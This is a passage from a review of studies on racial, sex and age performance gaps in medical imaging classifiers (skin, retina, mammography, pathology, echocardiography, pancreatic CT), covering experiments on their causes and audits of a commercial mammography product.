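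The two analyses also measured different things. Tjiu and Lu pooled results from published systems, some of them tested on smartphone photographs, and split patients into two groups of skin types. Lotfinia and colleagues tested simple classifiers on fixed features and used three groups. In Tjiu and Lu's meta-analysis, the AUC was 0.90 in specialist clinics and 0.81 in smartphone settings, a larger gap than the one between skin types. If photographs of darker skin within a study came more often from settings where classification is harder, differences in camera and clinic could explain part of the skin-type gap.

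### Retina

Lotfinia and colleagues used Harvard-FairVision, a collection of 10,000 retinal scans, to test eight models for glaucoma. The collection has only one scan per patient, which avoids the problem of repeated images. Of the 3,000 test patients, 2,334 were White, 422 Black and 244 Asian. The dataset records ethnicity separately from race, and 104 of the 3,000 were Hispanic.

No gap by race or ethnicity was significant in AUC, and unlike in chest X-rays, none was significant in sensitivity or false positive rate either. The test can detect gaps in these images when they are large enough, since the gap in false positive rate between age bands, with a median of 0.42, was significant in all eight models.

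The median critical value for the AUC gap was 0.077 by race and 0.097 by ethnicity. For two groups, the critical value is about 1.8 times the standard error of the gap, so the standard error of the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients is about 0.054. The 95% interval extends about 0.11 on either side of the measured gap. With 104 Hispanic patients, the study had roughly a 15% chance of detecting a true AUC gap of 0.05. To raise that to 80%, it would have needed about 1,300 Hispanic patients with the same mix of healthy and diseased eyes. The groups of Black and Asian patients are larger, but the study would probably have missed a gap of 0.05 in either of them too.

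The glaucoma models may therefore work equally well for all these groups or noticeably worse for Hispanic patients, because the data rule out only a large difference.

### Breast

The best-measured comparison outside chest X-rays comes from mammograms. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, Woo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify patches cut from mammograms as positive or negative. They used EMBED, a collection from four Emory University hospitals in Georgia with roughly equal numbers of Black and White women. A positive patch is a region that a radiologist marked for follow-up, and a negative patch is an unmarked region of similar size and position. The test set had 13,390 patches, 46% of them positive, from 5,404 women.

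| Group | Test patches | AUC with 95% margin | Marked regions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5,484 | 0.972 ± 0.005 | 8.2% |
| Black | 5,701 | 0.976 ± 0.005 | 6.9% |
| Other | 2,205 | 0.978 ± 0.007 | 6.2% |

The AUC was 0.004 higher for Black than for White women, with an interval of about −0.003 to 0.011. If additional patches from the same woman added no information beyond the first, the interval would widen to roughly −0.007 to 0.015. Both intervals lie within 0.02 of zero. Woo and colleagues did not set an equivalence margin in advance, but few other results in this field come so close to showing equality.

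The network was equally good across groups at finding what radiologists mark, but this is only weak evidence that it is equally good at finding cancer. Only 175 of the test patches contained a confirmed cancer, and more than nine in ten patches came from tissue that nobody had biopsied. As with the chest X-ray labels, a network that misses what the radiologists missed still scores well.

Woo and colleagues also examined whether race predicts the network's mistakes once other factors are held constant. Breast density differs between racial groups and falls with age, and dense tissue makes abnormalities harder to see, so a gap in error rates between racial groups could come from density rather than race. They fitted a logistic regression to the positive patches, using the woman's race, age and breast density, the biopsy result and the type of abnormality to predict whether the network missed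 each patch. A second regression, on the negative patches, used race, age and density to predict false alarms.

The network was slightly more likely to miss a marked region in White women (relative risk 1.21, p = 0.050). The regression estimated more than a dozen effects, so about one borderline result would be expected by chance. Race had no significant effect on false alarms after adjustment, but breast density had a large one. Compared with the reference group, the relative risk of a false alarm was 1.9 for heterogeneously dense breasts and 2.5 for extremely dense ones. A group with denser breasts would therefore get more false alarms from this network.

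The network missed 19% of positive patches showing architectural distortion, a pattern in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape, compared with 7% of all positive patches. The reported relative risk for distortion is only 1.037, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. The method for converting the regression results seems to shrink some of the relative risks towards 1, so the p values and raw miss rates are a better guide.

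A 2022 study by Yala and colleagues provides evidence on actual cancers. It tested a model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within five years. Lotfinia and colleagues retested the study's results on patients from Emory, where the smaller of two racial groups had 301 cases with cancer and 3,422 without. At a threshold chosen to match the specificity of an established risk calculator, sensitivity differed by 0.061, with a margin of about ±0.08, so a gap of 0.10 is possible even with 301 cancers. The false positive rate differed by 0.018. This was the only significant result of four, and it might not remain significant if some women contributed several mammograms.

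### Tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope, and classifiers can now sort digital images of these slices into cancer subtypes. A 2024 study by Vaidya and colleagues reported how well such classifiers worked for three racial groups. Lotfinia and colleagues compared the study's gaps in sensitivity between the best and worst groups with the gaps expected by chance.

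| Cases | Size of the smallest group | Sensitivity gap | Gap expected by chance | p value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ductal | 69 | 0.057 | 0.053 | 0.45 |
| Breast cancer, lobular | 55 | 0.175 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Lung cancer, adenocarcinoma | 100 | 0.079 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| Lung cancer, squamous cell | 26 | 0.073 | 0.087 | 0.60 |
| Brain tumour, IDH1 gene normal | 9 | 0.110 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
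| Brain tumour, IDH1 gene mutated | 15 | 0.295 | 0.128 | 0.04 |

The two lung cancer rows have almost the same gap, 0.079 for adenocarcinoma and 0.073 for squamous cell cancer, but only the first is significant. The smallest group has 100 patients for adenocarcinoma and 26 for squamous cell cancer, so the difference in significance doesn't show that the model treats racial groups unequally for one cancer and equally for the other. The gap of 0.295 for mutated brain tumours is only just significant, with 15 patients in the smallest group, so it probably overstates the true gap.

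Sensitivities alone also can't show whether a gap comes from how well a model ranks slides or from where its threshold is set. Each of these models classifies slides as either ductal or lobular cancer. If a model predicts ductal cancer more readily for one group of patients, its sensitivity for ductal cancer rises in that group and its sensitivity for lobular cancer falls, even if it ranks the slides equally well for everyone. The large gap for lobular cancer could arise this way, in which case a different threshold would correct it.

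### Heart ultrasound

The 2025 study *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* tested two published models for aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The models had to distinguish patients with any stenosis from patients without it, using scans from TMED-2, a dataset from Tufts Medical Center in Boston. One model, SAMIL, was also trained on TMED-2, while the other, PanEcho, was trained on scans from Yale. TMED-2 has 599 labelled scans, and its creators defined three ways of splitting them into training and test data, each with about 120 test scans.

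| Group | Labelled scans | Of these, without stenosis | Scans in each test split | SAMIL, average AUC (95% interval) | PanEcho, average AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 505 | 93 | 100–106 | 0.95 (0.87–1.00) | 0.89 (0.71–0.98) |
| Black | 27 | 11 | 4–5 | 0.52 (0.00–1.00) | 0.82 (0.00–1.00) |
| Asian | 43 | 15 | 6–7 | 0.87 (0.00–1.00) | 0.95 (0.00–1.00) |
| Latino | 17 | 8 | 3–8 | 0.61 (0.00–1.00) | 0.61 (0.00–1.00) |

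SAMIL appears to work far better for White patients than for Black patients, for whom its average AUC is close to guessing, but the researchers describe the difference as not statistically significant, even before correction for multiple testing. The Black patients' AUC was 0.50 in two test splits and 1.00 in the third. Four scans contain at most four pairs of a patient with stenosis and a patient without it, so reordering one pair changes the AUC by at least 0.25.

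The averages for the small groups are also probably too low. PanEcho ranked the scans of Black patients perfectly in all three splits, but its reported average is 0.82. That average comes from bootstrap resamples, and resampling cannot introduce ranking errors. Some resamples probably contained only patients with stenosis, or only patients without it, and the calculation counted their undefined AUCs as zero. The Latino results fit this explanation. In one split with three Latino scans, SAMIL has no AUC and PanEcho has an AUC of 0.00, although whether an AUC is defined depends on the patients, not the model. Counting undefined AUCs as zero lowers the average most in the smallest groups, so it can create a gap in favour of the majority even when a model makes no mistakes.

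PanEcho was not trained on TMED-2, so the researchers could have tested it on all 27 scans of Black patients together. At an AUC of 0.90, the margin would have been about ±0.12, which is wide but much more informative than an interval from 0 to 1. SAMIL needed some of the scans for training, so the data allow no conclusion about its performance on Black, Asian or Latino patients.

### Pancreatic tumours and a group with one positive scan

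In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 85,355 abdominal CT scans to test 12 models that detect pancreatic tumours. Their analysis by race uses Merlin, a Stanford cohort of 25,393 scans. For Pacific Islanders, the reported AUC ranges from 0.22 to 0.91 across models.

The number of patients behind these values can be worked out from the printed rates. Every model has a sensitivity of either 0% or 100% for Pacific Islanders, which suggests that only one scan had a tumour. With two such scans, at least one of the 12 models would probably have found one and missed the other. For 11 of the models, the specificity is a multiple of one sixteenth, such as 43.8% or 81.2%, so there were 16 scans without a tumour. The remaining model seems to have had slightly fewer. The same reasoning gives the counts for the other groups.

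| Group | Scans with a tumour | Scans without a tumour | Lowest and highest reported AUC across the 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48 | about 457 | 0.48–0.67 |
| Asian | 11 | 109 | 0.45–0.78 |
| Black | 2 | 69 | 0.31–0.66 |
| Pacific Islander | 1 | 16 | 0.22–0.91 |

The fewer tumours a group has, the more its AUC varies between models. Three of the 12 models are different sizes of a network called Swin UNETR. The smallest and the largest both have a specificity of 43.8% for Pacific Islanders, but the smallest has a reported AUC of 0.22 and the largest 0.72, entirely because only the largest found the group's one tumour.

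Each of these values is the average of the sensitivity and specificity at a single threshold, not an AUC in the usual sense. The paper describes the measure as the area under a ROC curve that gives scans with and without tumours equal weight, but the area under a curve drawn through one threshold equals that average. A value of 0.22 could therefore come from a model that ranks scans well but uses an unsuitable threshold, and the results can't separate a ranking difference from a threshold difference.

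The test groups are too small to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that racial disparities are "severe and systemic", which they base on most of the leading models having a sensitivity near zero for Black and Pacific Islander patients. A model that misses the only tumour in a group has a 95% interval for sensitivity of 0% to 97.5%, and one that misses both of two tumours has an interval of 0% to 84%. nnU-Net, one of the stronger models, found 46% of tumours in White patients and neither of the two in Black patients. If its true sensitivity were 46% for everyone, it would still have a 29% chance of missing both. Agreement between the models adds little evidence, because all 12 were trained on the same public dataset and tested on the same two tumours.

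Another cohort in the same benchmark, from the US East Coast, has more Black patients with tumours, about 20 judging from the printed rates. In this cohort, the model MedNeXt, which found no tumours in Black patients at Stanford, detected 55% of tumours in Black patients and 43% in White patients. nnU-Net detected 70% in Black patients and 85% in White patients. The margin of error on each gap is more than ±20 percentage points, so these results don't demonstrate a racial gap for either model.

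Researchers would need about 100 Pacific Islander patients with tumours to measure sensitivity for that group to within 10 percentage points. If tumours were as common as in the Stanford sample, they would have to scan about 1,600 Pacific Islanders instead of 17.

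## Experiments on why the gaps arise

Testing a finished model can reveal a gap but seldom explains it, because ethnic groups in hospital data differ in many ways. In an experiment, researchers change one thing, such as the mix of training patients or the accuracy of the labels, and check whether the gap changes too. The kind of gap also helps identify the cause, because some causes should produce a ranking difference and others only a threshold difference.

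*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) sorts the differences between groups in a dataset into three kinds: the disease may look different in the images, it may be more common in one group, or the labels may follow different rules. The paper calls a dataset unbiased if features that reveal the patient's group add nothing to what the visible signs of disease already predict about the label. Even a perfectly trained network will learn the bias in a biased dataset. It is impossible to tell from the images and labels alone which kind of bias is present, because opposing causal explanations that fit them can always be constructed.

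### Too few training images

A network that has seen few Asian patients may not have learned what a disease looks like in them. This should matter only if the disease, or the healthy tissue around it, looks different in that group, since otherwise the network would learn just as well from images of other patients. If either does look different, the expected result is a ranking difference.

Meissen, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection*, controlled the mix of patients used to train anomaly detectors, which learn from healthy images only and score each new image by how unusual it looks. A healthy patient from a group that was scarce in training may look unusual and get a high score, so we would expect more false alarms for that group, which is a threshold difference.

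The researchers used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. They kept the training set the same size while raising one group's share of it from 0% to 100%, and trained the model ten times at each share. Half the test images showed disease, and the groups were equal in size. Only MIMIC-CXR had enough images for an experiment on race, and only for Black and White patients.

The study's main measure, called subgroup-AUROC, is the chance that a random diseased image from the whole test set scores higher than a random healthy image from a given group. In the toy example, groups A and B both have an ordinary AUC of 0.75, but their subgroup-AUROCs are 0.63 and 0.83, because B's healthy images have lower scores than A's.

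A group's performance rose in a straight line with its share of the training data, with a correlation of 0.98 in the experiments on sex, 0.97 for age and 0.68 for race. The correlation for race also varied a lot between runs, and for White patients alone it was only 0.40. Equal shares did not produce equal performance for sex or age. In ChestX-ray14, for example, men scored 0.71 and women 0.60 with balanced training data. For race, balanced data left no significant difference, and Black and White patients also had about the same performance when the researchers trained on the hospital's natural mix of patients. The widely quoted conclusion that balanced data can't remove the gaps therefore comes from the experiments on sex and age.

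On ChestX-ray14, adding men to the training data lowered men's anomaly scores but did not raise their ordinary AUC. The training mix mainly shifted the scores of whole groups, as the mechanism predicts. Meissen and colleagues therefore argue for abandoning the ordinary group AUC, but the finding also counts against citing their result as evidence that models rank patients from under-represented groups less accurately.

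Anomaly detectors never see a diseased image in training, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. The closest evidence on race for ordinary classifiers comes from Lotfinia and colleagues, who found almost the same gap in false positive rate after race-balanced pretraining. The evidence on sex is better. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) describe earlier work by Larrazabal and colleagues in which chest X-ray classifiers did better for whichever sex supplied more of the training images, though large gaps remained for some diseases when both sexes supplied equal numbers.

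*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* (Alqarni, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied the racial mix of the data used to train networks to outline the prostate on scans, a step in planning radiotherapy. The study included 32 Black and 32 White patients from one London hospital trust, all scanned on the same type of machine and paired by age and prostate size. The person drawing the reference outlines did not know the patients' race. The researchers trained networks on five mixes of 24 patients, ranging from no Black patients to only Black patients, and used four-fold cross-validation to test every mix on all 64 patients.

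They scored each outline by its overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1. The overlap differed significantly between Black and White patients only when the training set contained no Black patients (p = 0.03). They did not correct for testing five mixes, and the usual correction would have required a p value below 0.01. In a combined analysis of all five mixes, White patients' advantage shrank by an estimated 0.006 for every 25 percentage points of Black patients added, or about 0.024 over the whole range (p = 0.041).

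This is weak evidence that under-representation causes racial gaps. A comparison of 32 patients with 32 others has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so there could be moderate gaps in the four mixes where the difference was not significant. Training sets of 24 patients are also far smaller than those used for most chest X-ray models. Another network, trained on 385 public scans of patients of unknown race, had a slightly higher median overlap for Black patients than for White patients (0.87 against 0.85). Outlining also doesn't involve ranking patients or applying a threshold to them, as classification does, so the experiment can't show which kind of gap a diagnostic model would develop.

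### Demographic shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Suppose a disease is half as common among Black patients as among White patients in the training data. A network that can recognise race can use it as a shortcut, improving its average accuracy by slightly lowering every Black patient's score. This should produce a threshold difference, with the network missing the disease more often in Black patients.

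Many researchers took this possibility seriously only after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks could recognise patients' race. The networks predicted self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, while the image networks were above 0.95. Removing bone density information made little difference to the networks' performance. One ninth of an X-ray was usually enough to predict race, and even images of four by four pixels gave results better than chance. The team could not identify any feature that explained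 how the networks did this.

Networks can predict race better from some kinds of image than from others. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds but did much worse on race, especially at a second institution. They seemed to predict race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

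### Why encoding race does not prove using it

Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race. This shows that the images contain information about race, but a network trained to find disease might ignore it. In such a network, a final layer calculates the disease score as a weighted sum of the image's features. Suppose one feature rises with heart size and another differs between Black and White patients. If the final layer gives the second feature a weight of zero, that difference has no effect on the score. A new classifier trained on the same two features could still predict race, perhaps perfectly.

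*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that compared diagnostic X-ray networks with a network trained only on everyday photographs, which could not have learned a link between race and lung disease. The X-ray networks encoded race about as strongly as the photograph network. If they had relied heavily on race, training on X-rays should have strengthened the encoding. The paper concludes that racial shortcut learning was minor, if it happened at all.

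The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, combining four findings, four demographic attributes, six training methods, twelve settings and three random starting points. For each model, they measured how well a new classifier could predict a patient's group from the model's features, and how much the rate of missed illness differed between groups. For pleural effusion, models that encoded race more strongly had larger gaps between Black and White patients (correlation 0.71). For "no finding", the correlation between how strongly models encoded age and the gap between age groups was 0.82.

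Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode a patient's group without using it, but they still interpret the correlation between encoding and the performance gap as a sign of shortcuts. This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because the printed p value for race implies that only about 30 models went into that correlation, all trained on the same dataset. A training setting that makes a network learn more from the images in general could strengthen the encoding and widen the gap without either causing the other.

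### Corrections that stop working elsewhere

The same study also ran a more informative test by changing how the models were trained. Two methods gave more weight to small or badly served groups, and two others penalised the network whenever a second network could guess the patient's group from the first network's features. On new patients from the Boston hospital, these methods could nearly close the gaps while keeping a similar overall AUC. For cardiomegaly, they removed most of a 20-point difference in missed cases between the oldest and youngest adults. One drawback was that, for "no finding", the fairer models' predicted probabilities matched the true rates less evenly across groups.

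Smaller gaps in Boston did not reliably predict smaller gaps elsewhere. Yang and colleagues tested the models on five other X-ray collections and compared the gaps for 16 combinations of finding and attribute. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps on the new data. In three more, the relation was positive but weak. Overall accuracy, by contrast, transferred well. CheXpert, from Stanford, is the only one of the five collections that records race, so the evidence on racial gaps at new hospitals comes from Stanford alone.

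Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps on the new data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. The reported p value, about 10⁻⁹³, is too small for a comparison of 42 settings and probably comes from counting bootstrap resamples, as in the CheXzero study, so it is weak evidence of how often the advice would hold at another hospital. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* quotes Haoran Zhang, a lead author, whose simpler advice is to train on one's own data whenever there is enough of it.

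A theorem in Jones and Glocker's primer helps explain why removing group information has such mixed results. If future patients resemble the training patients, removing group information that helps predict the label makes predictions worse, and an ideal network would not have encoded group information that doesn't help. Removal can improve predictions only if the link between group and label disappears in the hospital that uses the model. The theorem assumes ideal networks with unlimited data and covers only accuracy, so it doesn't rule out that removal narrows the gap in error rates.

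### Erasing demographic information

Researchers can test more directly whether a classifier uses demographic information by deleting that information. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, took features from existing networks, removed whatever a linear classifier could use to recognise sex, race or age, and trained disease classifiers on what remained. On CheXpert, this narrowed the gaps between age groups in the share of ill patients classified as healthy, which is good evidence that age information contributes to age gaps. The experiment does not show what race contributes, because they erased all three attributes at once and the improvement they emphasise is for age. A test set of 3,000 CheXpert patients would also include only about 160 Black patients.

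Erasure experiments can also mislead. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) removed age and sex from the features of six networks that analyse retinal photographs or chest X-rays. The AUC for disease fell in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 0.09. The networks may have relied on age and sex as a shortcut, but erasure might also have deleted genuine signs of disease, since ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc.

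To tell these explanations apart, Sharma paired each diseased patient with a healthy patient of nearly the same age and usually the same sex, so that neither attribute could predict the diagnosis. A loss caused by a shortcut should then vanish, while one caused by overlap should remain. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest the test could detect. The networks therefore seem to have used age and sex because these predicted the diagnosis in the datasets. For one glaucoma dataset, the result depends on only 79 pairs, matched by age alone.

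Sharma's study did not cover race, but its design would suit a study of race. A researcher would pair each sick patient with a healthy one from the same racial group and test whether erasing information about race still lowered the AUC.

### How hospitals take the images

Hospitals take some chest X-rays from back to front with the patient standing, and others from front to back, often at the bedside of someone too ill to stand. The front-to-back view makes the heart look larger. If one ethnic group gets bedside X-rays more often, its images will be harder to read on average, which should produce a ranking difference. If the view also shifts the classifier's scores, that would add a threshold difference.

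Bissoto and colleagues used subgroup discovery to look for such influences without deciding in advance which groups to compare. An algorithm sorted the test X-rays into 15 clusters by image features and by the predictions of their cardiomegaly classifier for CheXpert. AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.89 across the clusters, compared with 0.82 to 0.91 across groups defined by recorded information such as sex, race and view. They then checked which recorded characteristics were unusually common in each cluster. The clusters were most strongly associated with the view of the X-ray and the presence of tubes, wires and other devices. They had little association with race, except that Pacific Islanders were overrepresented in one cluster.

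Race may still have made a difference to the errors. The model ranked back-to-front images better than front-to-back images (AUC 0.90 against 0.85), while its ranking did not differ by race. But the sensitivity gap between Black and White patients was 0.17, at least as large as the 0.13 gap between the two views (0.59 against 0.46).

The method itself also produces some of the clusters' large gaps. Because the algorithm sorts images partly by the classifier's predictions, it can put nearly all the confident positives together. One cluster had a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, as any group of images would if the classifier called almost all of them positive. Bissoto and colleagues state that their associations do not establish causes. They did retrain the classifier to do better on a cluster with many pacemakers, and balanced accuracy on images with pacemaker annotations rose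 from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 images had such annotations, so the increase may be due to chance.

Olesen and colleagues came closer to a causal test. They used a similar method to study pneumothorax, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. A drain on an X-ray usually means that doctors have already diagnosed the patient, so a network that relies on drains gets good results on the dataset but is little use for finding new cases. The network's scores were higher for images with a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

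In CheXpert, half of the men and half of the women with a pneumothorax had a drain. Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. These drains wrongly raise the classifier's score, and this happened more often to men. The AUCs of men and women differed significantly on the original test patients (p < 0.001) but not after the researchers equalised the share of drains (p > 0.1). They attribute much of the known gap between the sexes to drains. The evidence is good, but only 972 CheXpert images had drain annotations, and a non-significant difference in a set of that size doesn't prove equality.

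Drains could also distort comparisons between ethnic groups. If patients from one group usually had their X-rays after treatment had begun, more of their positive images would show a drain, and the model would look better for them than it is. Testing this would require drain annotations for enough patients from each group.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the way hospitals take X-rays affects how networks recognise race, and that mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias. These factors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gichoya and colleagues could still predict race within a single hospital location and a single type of equipment, and most of the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested still had a significant gap in false positive rate among patients of similar age who were X-rayed from the same view at the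 same hospital.

### Wrong labels and who gets tested

Biased labels can make a model look better in the group they harm. In the toy example, group A's diseased images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, its healthy ones score 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the AUC is 0.75. If doctors overlooked the subtlest case, which scores 0.4, and labeled it healthy, the two remaining positive images would score higher than the five negative ones in 9 of 10 pairs, and the AUC would rise to 0.90. Sensitivity at the threshold of 0.45 would rise from 2/3 to 1, even though the model had not changed and still missed the same patient as the doctors.

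Missed diagnoses raise a group's AUC only if they fall on difficult cases, where the disease is subtle. If the doctors had instead missed the obvious case, which scored 0.9, the AUC would have dropped to 0.50. The average AUC over the three possible mistakes is 0.70, so random errors usually make the classifier look worse on a group.

Unequal testing can also bias labels, even when no doctor misreads an image. Many datasets count a patient who never had the confirming test as healthy. If doctors order the test less readily for one group, only that group's most obvious cases may be labeled positive. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) identifies this as a source of label bias in clinical machine learning.

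Wrong labels also affect what a model learns. Jones and Glocker write the model's prediction as a weighted sum over the groups:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, a) × p(a | x)

Here x is the image, y the label and a the group. The last term measures how clearly the image shows which group the patient belongs to. If the image shows this completely, the network can learn a separate rule for each group, and a group with wrong labels gets a wrong rule. If the image shows nothing about the group, all groups share one rule, and correct labels from the other groups reduce the effect of the errors.

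They tested this by relabelling 25% of the positive images in one group as negative, training on the result and testing on the original labels. The experiments covered eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, using skin, retinal and chest images. When a network identified the group with an AUC below 0.9, the wrong labels did no significant harm. Above that level, the easier the group was to identify, the more accuracy fell in that group, while the other group stayed mostly unharmed. A network could separate White from non-White patients with an AUC of 0.94 in CheXpert and 0.95 in MIMIC-CXR, so chest X-rays fall in the vulnerable range. The AUC for separating lighter from darker skin types in skin photographs was 0.89, just below that range.

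A network's encoding of race can therefore matter even when race doesn't help predict the disease and so can't act as a shortcut. If the network can recognise race, it can confine the harm from wrong labels to one group.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, measured how mislabelling one group affects error rates. Their network classified breasts in mammograms as dense or non-dense. They grouped the images by the maker of the X-ray machine, which the network could identify perfectly. Hologic machines supplied 89% of the images and Fujifilm machines 2.7%. For one maker at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as non-dense. They set the threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 10% in the validation data, once with correct validation labels and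 once with the wrong ones, and always tested on correct labels.

| Group with wrong training labels | Labels used to set the threshold | Sensitivity in that group | False positive rate in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm, no wrong labels | Correct | 0.923 | 0.069 |
| Fujifilm | Correct | 0.750 | 0.013 |
| Fujifilm | Wrong | 0.728 | 0.013 |
| Hologic, no wrong labels | Correct | 0.915 | 0.100 |
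| Hologic | Correct | 0.898 | 0.096 |
| Hologic | Wrong | 0.518 | 0.012 |

In the small group, wrong labels reduced both sensitivity and the false positive rate, as a threshold difference would. Correct validation labels did not help this group much, because the majority's images largely determine the threshold. In the large group, correct validation labels prevented nearly all the damage. When the validation labels are wrong, many truly dense breasts with high scores count as negative, so the threshold has to rise steeply to keep the apparent false positive rate at 10%. The model then misses almost half of the dense breasts.

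Like the Fujifilm group, an ethnic minority in a chest X-ray dataset is small and easy for a network to recognise. Young Hispanic patients in Boston also had both fewer detections and fewer false alarms. Label bias could therefore have caused that gap, but so could a shortcut or a difference in prevalence.

The imaging experiments test on correct labels, so they measure the harm to patients but not how wrong labels can make a model look better in an audit. Outside imaging, Ladhania, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups*, examined a model that uses health records and questionnaires to predict which surgical patients will keep taking opioids. Black patients made up less than 5% of the sample, yet the AUC was 0.93 for them and 0.86 for White patients (p = 0.004).

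The researchers then selected White patients who resembled the Black patients in age, pain, other illnesses and similar characteristics. The AUC for these White patients was 0.88 or 0.89, depending on how many they matched to each Black patient. The gap shrank from about 0.07 to about 0.04 and was no longer significant, partly because the matched comparison had fewer patients. Ladhania and colleagues explain that the Black patients included more people at very high and very low risk, who are easy to rank. They present this as a possible sign of unequal care before the data reached the model. Their analysis does not show that the labels were wrong.

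### Severity, anatomy and skin

A wider range of disease severity can raise an AUC in imaging too. If the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC depends only on how many standard deviations separate the two averages. A separation of 1.47 gives an AUC of 0.85. If late diagnosis, which Ferrante and Echeveste warned about, raises the separation to 1.8 in one group, that group's AUC is 0.90, although the model is no better at finding early disease.

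Anatomical differences can favor either group, and they should produce a difference in ranking performance that remains when the training data are balanced. Researchers can't vary anatomy experimentally, so they match patients or adjust for it statistically. Woo and colleagues linked breast density to false alarms, but Gichoya and colleagues could barely predict race from density at the same hospital system (AUC 0.54), so density is unlikely to cause much of a racial gap there. For performance gaps between the sexes on chest X-rays, Olesen and colleagues cite an earlier study by Weng and colleagues that tested and rejected biological differences as the explanation.

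Skin tone is the most plausible case of a physical difference causing a gap, since redness and pigment contrast less with dark skin. Dermatologists also did worse on dark skin in the Diverse Dermatology Images, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because they too may have trained mostly on pale skin.

### Controlled evidence and correlation

Controlled experiments have tested two possible causes of racial gaps. Jones and Glocker's relabelling experiment shows that underdiagnosis in the training labels can worsen a chest X-ray model's performance for non-White patients in particular. The researchers added the errors themselves, so the size of the effect in real hospital data depends on how many such errors the labels contain, which is unknown. Experiments that varied the share of Black patients in the training data found small effects in anomaly detectors at one hospital and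 in 64 prostate patients.

The evidence for racial shortcuts is mainly correlational, though the erasure experiments give controlled evidence for age and sex shortcuts. The experiment that equalised chest drains supports image-related causes for the gap between men and women. Racial gaps remained after matching on view, which suggests that image-related causes do not fully explain them. Late diagnosis, anatomy and skin tone have only observational support as causes. In chest X-rays, studies usually find that error rates differ by race while AUCs are similar. This pattern is compatible with shortcuts, wrong labels and differences in prevalence, and none of these experiments measured how much of an observed racial gap each one accounts for.

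## Audits and reporting surveys of commercial products

Researchers built nearly all the models described so far for their own studies. Hospitals buy finished products, usually with a threshold set by the company. If that threshold works differently across ethnic groups, the difference affects patients unless somebody corrects it. Few independent tests of these products compare ethnic groups. Two of the most informative come from breast screening in North Carolina and eye screening in London.

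### A mammography product at Duke

*Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm* (Nguyen, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested an FDA-approved product that reads digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture. The product was ProFound AI 3.0, made by iCAD, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood*.

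The researchers selected women whose screening examinations at Duke University between 2016 and 2019 showed no cancer, and who had no diagnosis of breast cancer or atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) in the next two years. From these they drew a random sample designed to spread across racial and ethnic groups. It had 1,316 White, 1,261 Black, 1,351 Asian and 927 Hispanic women, or 4,855 in all. This avoids the very small samples of minority patients common in hospital data.

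The product gives each examination a case score, which estimates how likely it is to show cancer, and a risk score, which estimates how likely the woman is to develop cancer within a year. The company supplies a threshold for each score. None of the women had cancer, so every score above a threshold was a false positive (RSNA, *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms*, 2024). The table gives the main differences found by a regression on race, age and breast density.

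| Score | Women | Compared with | Odds ratio for a false positive (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case score | Black | White | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Case score | Asian | White | 0.7 (0.5–0.9) |
| Case score | Aged 41–50 | Aged 51–60 | 0.6 (0.5–0.7) |
| Case score | Aged 71–80 | Aged 51–60 | 1.9 (1.5–2.5) |
| Risk score | Black | White | 1.5 (1.0–2.0) |
| Risk score | Aged 61–70 | Aged 51–60 | 3.5 (2.4–5.1) |
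| Risk score | Extremely dense breasts | Fatty breasts | 2.8 (1.3–5.8) |

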